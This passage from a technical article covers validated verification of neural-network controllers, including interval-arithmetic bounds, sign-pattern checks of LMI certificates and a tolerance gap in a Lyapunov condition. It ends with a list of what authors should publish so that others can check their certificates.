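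Interval arithmetic treats repeated copies of a variable as independent, so the order of operations can change the computed bounds. In a one-variable example, Harapanahalli and colleagues evaluate the same quantity in two algebraically equivalent ways. The first gives the interval from −5.75 to 1.5, which does not prove contraction. The second, which their method uses, gives −5 to 0, which does.

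The next step is to check every matrix within the intervals. Let C contain the midpoints and R the distances from the midpoints to the ends. For any vector v and any matrix A in the intervals,

vᵀAv ≤ vᵀCv + |v|ᵀR|v|,

where |v| contains the absolute values of v's entries. Now choose a diagonal matrix D with entries of 1 or −1, matching the signs in v, so that |v| = Dv. The right-hand side becomes vᵀ(C + DRD)v. It is therefore enough to check C + DRD for every pattern of signs.

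Checking a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables involves 1,024 sign patterns, compared with more than 10³⁰ combinations of interval endpoints. Only half of the patterns need checking, since reversing every sign gives the same matrix. The same check would be impossible for a 100-neuron recurrent network, whose 200-row matrix would have about 10⁶⁰ patterns. For that matrix, subtracting the worst-case error from the diagonal is more pessimistic but takes only one factorisation.

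These intervals describe how the matrix varies across a region. To cover rounding errors as well, the computation must round the endpoints outwards and use a validated test for each sign pattern. This is a smaller change than it would be in a typical SDP workflow, because the computation already carries bounds at every step.

Bound-based methods can also have tolerances of their own. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to verify a Lyapunov function V by splitting a region into boxes and bounding the change in V on each. One of their examples requires

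V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

The tolerance is there because a strict inequality can't hold at the rest point, where the left-hand side is zero. But the condition implies only that V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the state stays in the region, V must approach or fall below 10⁻⁵, but it need not reach zero. Completing the stability proof would require a separate argument near the rest point, such as an LMI for the local behaviour.

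Hamelbeck and Schiffer mention an earlier method, by Guo and colleagues, that uses interval arithmetic to compute validated Lipschitz bounds for recurrent networks. They describe it as especially useful for short sequences of low-dimensional data. It assumes a fixed initial state, so it doesn't cover the initialisation errors that RNN-SDP was designed to include. RNN-SDP can handle this broader problem, and validation would make its bounds as rigorous as the interval method's.

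### What authors should publish

A reader should be able to check a certificate without running a solver or guessing what a symbol means. For an LMI certificate, that requires:

- The network's weights and biases exactly as stored, their number format, and the activation functions. Detailleur and colleagues, for example, propose polynomial-based substitutes for tanh. A certificate for a substitute does not cover a network that uses tanh itself.
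- The plant matrices after conversion to discrete time, with any intervals for uncertain entries.
- P, Λ and the claimed rate or bound at full precision. For a designed controller, this includes the gain it actually uses.
- The full list of premises. Besides the main inequality, these may include P ≻ 0, a unique solution for an implicit controller's hidden units, a region in which the slope limits hold, and an exact rest point. The last can fail in a tanh network with biases if the theorem assumes that the controller's output at x = 0 is exactly zero.
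- The solver's version, settings and final status, along with the margin recomputed from the returned matrices and the size of their entries.
- A short program that rebuilds the inequality from the weights and runs a validated test, such as Rump's version of Cholesky.

The weights are the most important item because, with them and the plant, another researcher can look for a new certificate even if the original matrices are lost or badly rounded. P and Λ alone are not enough to prove anything about an unknown network. The solver's settings help explain a failure, but a proof doesn't depend on them.

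Authors who optimise a rate or a bound should publish the slightly weaker value that passes the check. They can still report the solver's optimum as a numerical estimate. For a recurrent network with 100 neurons and no biases, the weights and the certificate total about 15,000 numbers, or 120 kilobytes in double precision.
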